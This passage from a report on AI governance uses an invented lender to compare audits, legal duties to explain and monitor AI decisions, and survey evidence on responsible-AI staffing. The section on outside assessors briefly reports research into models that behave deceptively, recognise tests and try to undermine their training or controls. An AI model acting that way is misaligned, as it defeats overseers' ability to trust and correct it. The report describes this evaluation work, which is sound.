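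Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists further factors, including explainability, the effect on customers and whether the bank can reverse a decision. Before launch, a bank may write down what a system is for, what it must not do, which data it can reach and when someone should suspend it. The framework distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an action before it happens, from a human "on the loop", who watches and can step in. If the lender's chatbot gained the power to move payment dates, an employee on the loop might be enough, because the lender can easily undo the change, but reports to a credit bureau would justify approval in advance.

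This framework does not create enforceable requirements either, but it is more useful to the lender than SR 26-2 for classifying the CV-screening tool. This is because it covers customers as well as the bank's finances, and the lender can easily extend it to job applicants.

### An internal audit and an external one

An internal audit tests whether a company follows its own rules. Suppose the lender's policy requires staff to investigate every high-tier alert within five working days and forbids any change to the credit model without a validator's approval. To check compliance with both rules, the auditor needs access to the alert log, the validators' reports and the engineers' record of software releases, and must be free to choose which cases to examine.

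The auditor picks 25 of the year's alerts at random. Staff investigated 19 on time and four late, and never investigated the other two. To check approvals, the auditor looks for a form for each of the 12 software releases and finds that one has none. Starting from the forms instead would miss unapproved releases, because they have no form.

The report should go to the head of lending and to the board or its audit committee. It states each failure, its possible effect, who must correct it and by when. It should also state the limits of the sample. Two ignored alerts out of 25 prove that the process can fail, but the true share of ignored alerts could be anywhere from about 1% to 26%. The auditor draws a new sample three months later, because a promise to do better or a new written procedure is not enough to close the finding.

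An external audit gives people outside the company a reason to believe the results, provided that the company does not control the evidence. Suppose the lender hires an auditor to test its CV-screening tool for bias against women. The auditor takes the records of all 600 applicants directly from the system, because the personnel department might leave out awkward cases, deliberately or not. A common criterion is the impact ratio:

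impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group selected most often

The tool put forward 120 of 400 men, or 30%, and 45 of 200 women, or 22.5%. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.75, below the 0.8 that US regulators have long used as a rule of thumb. If the tool treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 20. The auditor could then change only the names on the CVs and run them again. If the rankings changed, the tool would be reacting to the names. Otherwise, the gap might come from something else on the CVs, such as career breaks, and the lender would have to ask whether the jobs justify that criterion.

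The lender pays the auditor and may hire one again next year, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Publishing the audit helps because other people can check the method. A contract that lets the auditor report a refusal to provide data also helps.

### What New York City's audit law achieved

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, the best-known test of compulsory AI audits, in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary with impact ratios and notify applicants. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

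For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some probably used no such tool, and the law applies only where a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer that posts no audit has no tool, has decided its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law.

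Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who had worked on the audits and concluded that the law had not created an effective audit system. Auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and the companies that make the tools. The law was also unclear about who counts as an independent auditor.

Enforcement was weak too. New York's State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city agency in charge had received only two complaints in two years. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool if nobody has disclosed its use. The agency had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

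None of this research measured whether hiring became fairer at the employers that published audits, so the effect of a completed audit is unknown. It does show that an audit requirement achieves little if companies decide whether it applies to them and nobody checks. The lender can avoid this weakness internally by letting the auditor, not the head of personnel, decide which systems belong in the inventory.

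### When the provider holds the evidence

The lender answers to job applicants for its CV-screening tool, but the provider holds most of the evidence about how the tool works. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Piernot describes this as a general problem in the European Union, where the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the records to do so. One decision may pass through a software supplier, a cloud service and the company that built the underlying model. Customers often log inputs and outputs, but not the model's version, the documents it retrieved or the thresholds that shaped the result.

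If the provider updated its model in June and a rejected applicant later challenged a ranking from March, the lender would need the provider to have kept the old version.

The Federal Reserve expects banks to apply model risk management principles to the models they buy, even when a supplier withholds its code or data. A bank should learn what it can about a product's design, development data and performance, monitor its results, and document any adjustments it makes to suit its business. SR 11-7 was stricter in its wording, which applied validation equally to suppliers' models and those built in-house.

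The lender has the most influence over the provider before it signs the contract. It could require notice of every update, a version number with each ranking, access to logs during a dispute and permission for outside tests. If the provider refuses, the lender can look for updates by having the model rank the same 200 old CVs every week and checking whether the order changes. Detecting updates also protects the approval step, because an unannounced update is in effect a new model that nobody at the lender has approved.

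A contract rarely transfers much of the financial risk to the supplier. According to American Banker's column, suppliers cap their liability at 12 months of fees, while courts are holding the company that uses the system responsible. If the CV-screening tool cost the lender $30,000 a year and a discrimination case cost $200,000, the lender would have to find at least $170,000 elsewhere. Its insurance might not cover that, since standard policy terms introduced in January 2026 allow US insurers to exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The cost of checking a cheap tool can also make it expensive.

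### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

The companies that build the most capable models have recently begun to let some outsiders see evidence that customers cannot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this access. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, points out that outside testers often saw only the finished model shortly before release. They could not examine what happened when the company used earlier versions internally, or whether its monitoring covered every use. Models may also recognise a test, as Claude Opus 4.6 did. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator itself. Still, the gaps are real, and more tests of the finished model would not close them.

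Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to that of its employees. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and report reasoned conclusions. It expects them to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Sizov (2026), in a Ukrainian news article that quotes the terms, reports that six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams.

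Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

METR's first results under high access show how much these limits matter. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. Even narrow categories can cover most of the important evidence when the subject is a company's research. Readers learn METR's opinion and that evidence is missing, but they have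 to trust METR's assessment of that evidence.

The arrangement did not stop METR from disagreeing with its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Such disagreement is valuable because a threshold has little effect if only the company that must act on it decides when a model has crossed it.

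OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own training or the controls on them. Apollo obtained the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, which studies the behaviour of AI agents, says that Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

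In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the company's pilot as much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act without being forced to, but concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge. Assessors on a short project with a defined scope can answer the question they were given, but they are less likely to find a problem that nobody thought to include, like the transcripts that Anthropic's first search for break-ins missed.

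Anthropic compares its arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. But a bank can't decline to be examined, while METR and the others work under agreements with the companies they assess. These assessors also look at different issues from the ones a lender deals with daily. If the invented lender rents its chatbot's model from one of these companies, a favorable assessment may reassure it that the model does not undermine its developer's controls, but the lender would still have to check for itself that the chatbot quotes the right late-payment fee.

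## What the law requires companies to explain and to monitor

The hypothetical lender can decide how often to review its chatbot and whether to hire an outside auditor. It has much less choice about explaining a refusal to an applicant, because many countries require lenders to do so. The lender must fund its legal duties first, so managers can divide only what is left of the budget.

The law imposes four duties on companies, and each serves different people. A duty to explain a decision benefits the person affected. A duty to make a system understandable benefits its operator, such as a loan officer who has to interpret a score. A monitoring duty requires the company to keep checking a system in use, and a reporting duty requires it to tell an authority about serious incidents. Meeting one duty does not satisfy the others. For instance, a regulator cannot learn from a clear refusal letter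 whether the model still works.

In the European Union, companies' duties to explain and monitor AI come mainly from the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The main US law for lenders is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and South Korea has the AI Basic Act. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises banks and insurers, sets out its expectations in *Guideline E-23* (2025), which is not a statute.

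| Duty | Law or guideline | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a decision to the person affected | GDPR, Article 15 | Companies that make significant decisions by automated means | May 2018 |
| Explain a decision to the person affected | AI Act, Article 86 | Deployers of certain high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 formally; probably 2 December 2027 in practice |
| Explain a decision to the person affected | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lenders | 1970s |
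| Explain a decision to the person affected | AI Basic Act | Companies offering high-impact AI | 22 January 2026 |
| Make the system understandable to its operator | AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Make the system understandable to its operator | Guideline E-23 | Federally regulated financial institutions | 1 May 2027 |
| Monitor the system in use | AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
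| Monitor the system in use | AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 formally; probably 2 December 2027 in practice |
| Monitor the system in use | Guideline E-23 | Federally regulated financial institutions | 1 May 2027 |
| Report serious incidents | AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 formally; probably 2 December 2027 in practice |

The AI Act dates in the table are for stand-alone systems, such as those used in lending and hiring.

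### When the AI Act applies

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect. Usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, it postpones the main rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review notes that Annex III includes employment and credit assessment, so the lender's CV-screening tool and credit model fall under the 2027 date. The annex exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so the fraud model is not high-risk.

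The Omnibus postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which classify systems as high-risk and set requirements for them. Post-market monitoring, incident reporting and the right to an explanation are in Chapter IX, which still applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial copy of the Act, gives that date for incident reporting.

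However, these Chapter IX duties concern high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a credit model high-risk is one of the postponed rules. The most natural reading is that the duties have little to apply to before December 2027. The amended article on starting dates does not address whether they are delayed too, so a cautious lender would not rely on this reading.

High-risk systems that are on the market or in service before the postponed rules start are also exempt from the Act's high-risk duties until their design changes significantly. A credit model that the lender was using in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years. The exemption covers every copy of the same type and model, so a provider that had sold one copy of a CV-screening tool before the rules started could sell the same version to the lender in 2029 under the same exemption.

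This gives companies a reason to keep old models, even when monitoring shows that a redesign would be better. A lender that retrains its model every year would also need legal advice on whether retraining counts as a significant change.

Some transparency rules did start in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an alert for companies, describes them as the main new compliance task for that date. Customers must be able to tell that the lender's chatbot is not a person. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to make AI-generated content detectable as such. Neither rule entitles a customer to know why the chatbot quoted the wrong late-payment fee.

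### What the AI Act requires

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it properly. Providers must also supply instructions that cover accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it. Neither article prescribes a method such as SHAP, and a readable scorecard might satisfy both.

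Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The two articles can conflict, because making a system easier to interpret may also worsen automation bias, as the MIT Solve experiment suggests.

The lender built its credit model and uses it under its own name, which makes it both provider and deployer. It is only the deployer of the CV-screening tool. *Article 26*, in the European Commission's online copy of the official text, sets out deployers' duties. The lender must assign oversight of the tool to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and monitor the tool according to the provider's instructions. It must also tell job applicants that it uses the tool in decisions about them. If the lender has reason to think that the tool presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights,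 it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

Deployers must keep a system's logs for at least six months. If the lender deleted the credit model's logs after six months, it could not check any of the model's predictions, because repayment results take 12 months. Regulated financial institutions keep these logs as part of their records under financial law, which may require them to keep the logs longer.

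The AI Act treats financial institutions as having met their duty to monitor if they follow the internal governance rules in financial law. This provision depends on the type of company rather than the type of system, so it appears to cover a bank's hiring tool too. But rules written to protect a bank's finances may not lead anyone to check whether the tool is fair to job applicants.

Providers have a broader monitoring duty under Article 72, which requires them to systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. The Omnibus replaces a planned compulsory template for the monitoring plan with a voluntary one, which the European Commission must publish with guidance by 2 September 2027. That leaves companies only three months to use it before the main rules start.

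Article 73 of the EU AI Act generally gives providers at most 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, and less for deaths and some other cases. One aim, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), is to give authorities an early warning of harmful patterns. The Commission had not published the final guidance when the Future of Privacy Forum released *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* in summer 2026.

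The definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The 600 wrongful refusals caused by Bureau A's faulty feed would not qualify merely because there were so many. They might qualify if the error had affected one ethnic group far more than others, in breach of discrimination law. To find out, the lender would need to know the ethnicity of the people refused. The Omnibus lets companies process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to strict safeguards that include deleting the data afterwards.

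The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most Annex III systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if an employee made the final decision.

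The consumer organisation BEUC campaigned for this right, and its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that an explanation must let people challenge a decision effectively. But Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. According to a legal commentary published by AlgoSoc, the article's practical impact is likely to be limited because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR.

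Article 86 may add even less for loan applicants, because the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive also lets consumers ask for an explanation and a human review of an automated credit assessment. National versions of the directive were due to apply from 20 November 2026. Article 86 could matter more to a job applicant whom a recruiter rejected after reading the CV tool's ranking, because the GDPR right applies mainly to decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

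### The Court of Justice on credit scores

The leading case on what a company must explain is *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by the scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked how the scoring company had reached its result.

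Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not follow them. The court suggested that a company might instead give a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how far different data would have changed the result.

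The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that an explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. A letter would fail this standard if it were accurate but too vague for the person to challenge the decision, or if it were clear but misdescribed what the model did.

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy. Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosure would endanger a company's trade secrets, as datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* explains. The ECJ rejected such a blanket rule. A company can still protect its algorithm, but it must show any information it considers secret to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

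For the lender, this is another reason to negotiate access before buying the CV-screening tool. If the tool automatically rejected someone who then asked for an explanation, the lender would need to obtain a usable one, or at least be able to get the disputed information to the authority. It could not just reply that the provider considered its method confidential.

A decision may fall under these rules even if an employee signs off on it. In an earlier case about the German company SCHUFA, the court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it, according to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The scoring company then owes the person an explanation. The lender makes its own scores, but if its loan officers almost always followed them, it would have a weak argument that people, not the model, were making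 the decisions.

A company has to provide this information only if a person requests it, and normally has one month to do so. The maximum fine for violating this right is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The general maximum for breaching deployers' duties under the AI Act is €15 million or 3%, so explanation carries the larger legal risk when judged by maximum fines.

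### Refusal notices in the United States

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before machine learning was used to make the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. The notice must either state the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to request them. A statement that the applicant did not reach the required score or meet the lender's internal standards is not sufficient.

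The official commentary on Regulation B requires a lender's reasons to accurately describe the factors it considered, and suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of employment" as a reason without saying how many years would have been enough. US law guarantees an answer to more people than the GDPR does, but the answer can be less informative.

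The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it concluded that a lender may not use a complex algorithm that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it warned lenders not to tick the closest item on the bureau's sample form when the true reason was not listed.

In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, so a lender should check the current status of both circulars before citing either. Its obligations are the same either way, because the circulars only interpreted the Act and Regulation B, which themselves require lenders to give specific reasons.

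The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to explain refusals but not to monitor a model's accuracy. SR 26-2 describes monitoring for large banks but is not enforceable in itself. A small US lender could therefore have a strict federal duty to explain each refusal but no general federal duty to check whether its model still predicts defaults.

### Canada and South Korea

Canada's Guideline E-23 has the opposite emphasis. From 1 May 2027, OSFI expects every federally regulated bank, insurer, and trust and loan company to manage the risks of its models throughout their lives. The new version extends the guideline from models that produce quantitative estimates to anything that "processes input data to generate results" (Deeth Williams Wall, *New guidance for AI models*). That is broad enough to include a chatbot, which SR 26-2 leaves out.

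OSFI expects standards for how often staff monitor each model and what they measure, thresholds that trigger action, and plans for a model's failure. It also expects an independent review after certain events, including a change in how data are defined. Bureau A's switch from the code 999 to a blank field would be such a change. If the bureau announced the switch, a lender that followed the guideline might have reviewed the credit model right away.

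The guideline leaves more room for judgement about explanation. The level of explanation OSFI expects depends on a model's purpose, autonomy and possible effect on customers, and on other regulations. An institution can consider alternative controls for black-box models. OSFI's *Backgrounder* confirms that the guideline does not prohibit any type of model.

OSFI asks institutions to communicate explanations to "stakeholders", meaning the people who build, use and govern the model. This does not include customers, so E-23 gives a refused applicant no right to an explanation. Other laws may provide that right. Quebec's privacy law, for example, lets people ask for the reasons and main factors behind a fully automated decision.

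South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, sets explanation and oversight duties for high-impact AI, including systems that assess people for jobs or loans. Companies must manage the risks of such AI, have someone supervise it and tell people in advance that they use it. They also need a plan for explaining the system's results, the main criteria behind them and the data used to train it. A separate duty to monitor and respond to safety incidents covers only systems trained with extremely large amounts of computing power.

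Companies have to provide these explanations only as far as is technically feasible. A Korean lender that uses a neural network might use this exception to excuse a vague answer. Regulation B has no such exception. The Korean government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines, which are capped at 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

### One declined applicant

In the earlier example, the lender refused an applicant because the credit model estimated a risk of 0.30, above the limit of 0.20. SHAP attributed 0.12 of the difference from the average to debt and 0.08 to payment history. Suppose the lender is subject to each of these laws in turn and sends the applicant only the two SHAP values.

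| Place | What the applicant can expect to learn | Do the two SHAP values satisfy the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The specific principal reasons | No, but they can help identify the reasons |
| European Union | On request, which data the lender used and how they led to the result | No, they need an explanation in plain words |
| Canada | Nothing under E-23; in Quebec, on request, the reasons and main factors | No, but they can help identify the factors |
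| South Korea | The main criteria behind the result, as far as technically feasible | Probably not without a description of the criteria |

In the United States, the letter could give "amount of existing debt" and "missed payments" as the reasons, without any numbers. If the lender relied on a credit bureau's file, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the bureau and tell the applicant about the right to dispute errors.

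The commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to choose the reasons it gives an applicant. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of applicants who barely passed. SHAP gives the same result as the first method if the model adds up points for each factor and the comparison group is all applicants, because each factor's Shapley value is then the applicant's points minus the average for that factor.

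The lender's model also reacts to combinations of debt and missed payments, so this equivalence does not hold. The commentary allows other methods that produce substantially similar results, but the lender would have to test whether SHAP does. The choice of comparison group can reverse the order of this applicant's two reasons, but that would do little harm because the letter would list both. If the model had 20 inputs, the choice could determine which four reasons the letter lists.

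In the European Union, the lender could write that it used the applicant's debts and payment record, that heavy debt and missed payments together raised the estimated risk above its limit, and that the model would have accepted the same application with a third less debt. SHAP cannot support the last statement, so the lender has to check it by running the model on the application with the debt reduced by a third.

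If the applicant later asked for an explanation under Article 86, the lender would also have to explain the model's role in the decision. The lender would need its decision log to show whether the model refused the application automatically or an officer reviewed it first, because an attribution does not show this. Part of the explanation therefore depends on records the lender also keeps for monitoring.

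### Where one duty cannot replace another

Even if monitoring showed that the credit model predicted defaults perfectly, the lender would still have to give its 4,000 refused applicants a month the reasons the law requires. A US lender could not defend itself with London's argument that demonstrated accuracy should count for more than an explanation. If it can't identify the specific reasons for a refusal, it can't lawfully base the refusal on that model.

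A company that writes good refusal letters must still monitor its model properly. The letters from the month of the faulty feed might have complied with Regulation B, because they named a factor that the model had used, even though the data behind it were false. Some applicants would have noticed the error and complained, but Article 26 and OSFI both require the company to check for itself rather than wait for complaints.

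Explanation duties also do little for people whom a model wrongly accepts. If the credit model began approving loans too easily, some borrowers would take on debts they could not repay, and none of them would receive a refusal letter. The lender would discover the problem only by monitoring missed payments and defaults.

The law leaves companies more freedom to save money on monitoring than on explanation. OSFI expects less monitoring of less risky models, and Article 72 requires a monitoring system proportionate to the risks. The right to an explanation is much less flexible. The customer in C-203/22 was entitled to an explanation over a phone contract worth about €10 a month, and a US consumer who is refused a small loan has the same right to specific reasons as one who is refused a mortgage.

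## How companies staff and fund the work

Recent surveys suggest that most responsibility teams are small and usually belong to a security, risk, privacy or legal department, and that most of their members consider them underfunded. None of the surveys described here shows how companies divide spending or staff time between explanation and monitoring. The best available substitute is evidence about which risks companies act on and which controls they describe.

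### The surveys and who ran them

In spring 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) surveyed executives and received 1,221 responses. According to BCG, the respondents came from 70 countries and 29 industries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of the field, uses a survey that Stanford ran with the consultancy McKinsey. According to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), about 500 organisations outside China answered it between December 2025 and January 2026.

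The most detailed figures on team size come from a spring 2024 survey of 671 people in 45 countries by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025) uses this survey. *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde, 2025) describes a newer IAPP survey from 2025, but the IAPP planned to publish team sizes and budgets separately.

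All these organisers benefit if companies decide they should do more. BCG and McKinsey sell advice, and the IAPP sells training and certificates. Credo AI, the IAPP's partner for the 2025 report, sells governance software. Many of the respondents also work in AI governance, so they are unlikely to say that its budget is too large.

### Team size and budget

In the IAPP survey, 78% of respondents expected their organisation to need between one and ten people for AI governance over the next year. The invented lender, with ten responsibility staff, would be at the top of that range. Only 10 of the 671 respondents thought they would need no additional staff, yet just 8% said their organisation was recruiting an AI governance professional.

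Existing employees fill much of this gap, especially privacy specialists. In IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report*, 80% of respondents had taken on duties beyond their privacy job, and 68% of those, or more than half of all respondents, had taken on AI governance. Privacy specialists may also have fewer colleagues to share the work with. ISACA, a professional association, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals for its 2026 report and found a median privacy team of five people, down from eight a year earlier.

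In Fuelle and Sentinella's survey, 64% of respondents said their AI governance budget was insufficient for what their organisation had to achieve, and 18% said it was sufficient. The share calling it insufficient dropped sharply only among organisations with budgets above $5 million, where it was 31%, compared with 55% among those with $1 million to $4.9 million.

In five of the six departments that most often run AI governance, more than 60% of respondents reported an AI governance budget below $100,000. In many countries, that would barely pay one experienced data scientist for a year. Either the respondents left out salaries, or other departments were paying the people who did the work. In both cases, the AI governance budget covers only part of the effort.

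The amounts in the AI Index are larger, probably because McKinsey asked about all investment in responsible AI, including specialists, technical systems and legal services. Among organisations with revenue under $1 billion, 40% expected to invest less than $1 million and another 40% between $1 million and $5 million. Among those with revenue of at least $30 billion, 41% expected to invest $25 million or more. Because the question combines all kinds of spending, the answers don't show how companies divide it between explainability and monitoring.

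McKinsey also reports that organisations investing at least $25 million have more mature programmes and are far more likely to gain financially from AI. However, organisations that can afford $25 million tend to be very large and may gain more from AI for other reasons, so the comparison doesn't show that a smaller company would profit by spending more.

### Where the team belongs

The two surveys disagree about which department usually leads.

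| Department with primary responsibility | AI Index survey | IAPP survey |
|---|---|---|
| Information security | 21% (includes fraud and privacy) | 5% |
| Privacy | Counted under security | 22% |
| Risk or compliance | 19% | Mostly counted under legal |
| Legal | 6% | 22% (includes compliance) |
| Dedicated AI governance roles | 17% | Very few |
| Data and analytics, or data governance | 13% | 10% |
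| IT or engineering | 8% | 17% |

Some of the disagreement comes from the categories and some from the IAPP's choice of respondents, since an association of privacy professionals will hear from many companies where privacy staff are in charge. In the AI Index, the share of organisations where dedicated roles lead rose from 14% to 17% in a year. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes this as a 17% expansion in such roles, but these figures don't measure the number of jobs.

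In the IAPP survey, the most senior AI governance employee ultimately reported to the general counsel in 23% of organisations, the chief executive in 17% and the chief information officer in 14%. Chief executives may be involved more often than those reporting lines suggest. Board Agenda's *McKinsey the state of AI 2025* (2025) cites a separate survey of 1,491 participants, in which 28% of respondents at organisations using AI said the chief executive was responsible for overseeing AI governance.

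The department a team sits in affects which work it can do itself. A lawyer can judge whether a refusal letter satisfies Regulation B, but can rarely test whether the stated reasons match how the model reached its decision, or whether the applicant population has changed. Someone from another department has to run those tests, and the cost may then appear in an engineering or product budget. This is another reason it is hard to tell from company accounts how spending is divided between explanation and monitoring.

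Mastercard, one of the companies that described their programmes to Fuelle and Sentinella, has a small central team of lawyers, compliance officers, policy experts and data scientists. The team screens the company's AI projects, concentrates on the riskier ones and brings in other specialists as needed. A council of senior leaders reviews anything that might be high-risk. At the Canadian telecommunications company TELUS, any employee can join a "purple team" that looks for weaknesses in AI systems and ways to fix them before release. This spreads the testing well beyond the responsibility staff, but volunteers might not keep checking a system month after month.

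In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team*, 11 of 12 panellists wanted a central team to set standards for responsible AI and other departments to carry them out. According to the article, a central team without clear decision rights will have the responsibility but not the authority to succeed.

Fuelle and Sentinella suggest that privacy or ethics departments make better leaders than IT or audit. They base this partly on how confident respondents were about complying with the EU's AI Act. Where privacy led, 67% were confident, compared with 36% where IT led. Where audit led, 38% were not at all confident. These figures measure confidence rather than actual compliance, and auditors may be less confident because they have looked more closely.

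McKinsey found that organisations with clear ownership averaged as much as 2.6 on its four-level maturity scale, while those without an accountable department averaged 1.8. But governance is one of the five things the scale measures, so a company probably raises its score just by naming an owner.

### Which risks companies act on

Two questions in the AI Index survey come closest to comparing explanation and monitoring. Respondents said which AI risks were relevant to their organisation and which it was actively mitigating.

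| Risk | Relevant, 2024 | Relevant, 2025 | Mitigated, 2024 | Mitigated, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 60% | 74% | 55% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 66% | 72% | 53% | 61% |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 63% | 50% | 53% |
| Explainability | 40% | 36% | 26% | 23% |
| Equity and fairness | 34% | 30% | 29% | 22% |

About three times as many organisations were acting on inaccuracy as on explainability, and the gap had widened between the two surveys. The increase for inaccuracy is too large to be due to chance, but the small falls for explainability could easily be, because the surveys had different respondents. The earlier survey covered more than 750 leaders in 38 countries, according to McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*.

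These figures count organisations, not money, so they do not show that companies spend three times as much on monitoring. A company that tested a chatbot once before launch could say it was mitigating inaccuracy, and a lender that writes careful refusal letters might count them under regulatory compliance rather than explainability. Many respondents may also use AI mainly to draft text or search documents, where nobody has a legal right to an explanation. Three of the invented lender's four systems affect decisions about people, so it has more reason than most companies to work on explainability.

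BCG's results suggest that many companies do little technical work on either explainability or monitoring. In its survey, 85% of respondents said they were implementing responsible AI, up from 52% in 2022, but only 25% had a fully mature programme. Companies tended to start with policies and training, and often neglected testing and evaluation. BCG sells testing tools, so it has an interest in reporting this neglect, though it also had an interest in finding that its clients were doing well.

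Evidence about tools is patchier. BCG told Fuelle and Sentinella that it had compared the commercial products for managing AI risk, found none that met its needs and built its own. The tool lists every project with its risks and required safeguards, but it is mostly a record of reviews and does not measure models in use. MIT Sloan Management Review cites a forecast that the explainability market will reach $16.2 billion by 2028. The forecast is weak evidence of what companies spend now, particularly since vendors, like some business writers, can use "explainability" loosely.

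Financial companies often depend on someone else's tools and models. The Bank of England ran its fourth survey of AI in the sector, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), with the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, reports that 86% of firms use AI, up from 75% in the Bank's 2024 survey of the same title. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that outside suppliers' AI is now in 53% of the systems that matter most. For those systems, companies have to spend part of the responsibility budget on negotiating access and testing outputs, as the lender does for its CV-screening tool.

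### Who uses explanations inside companies

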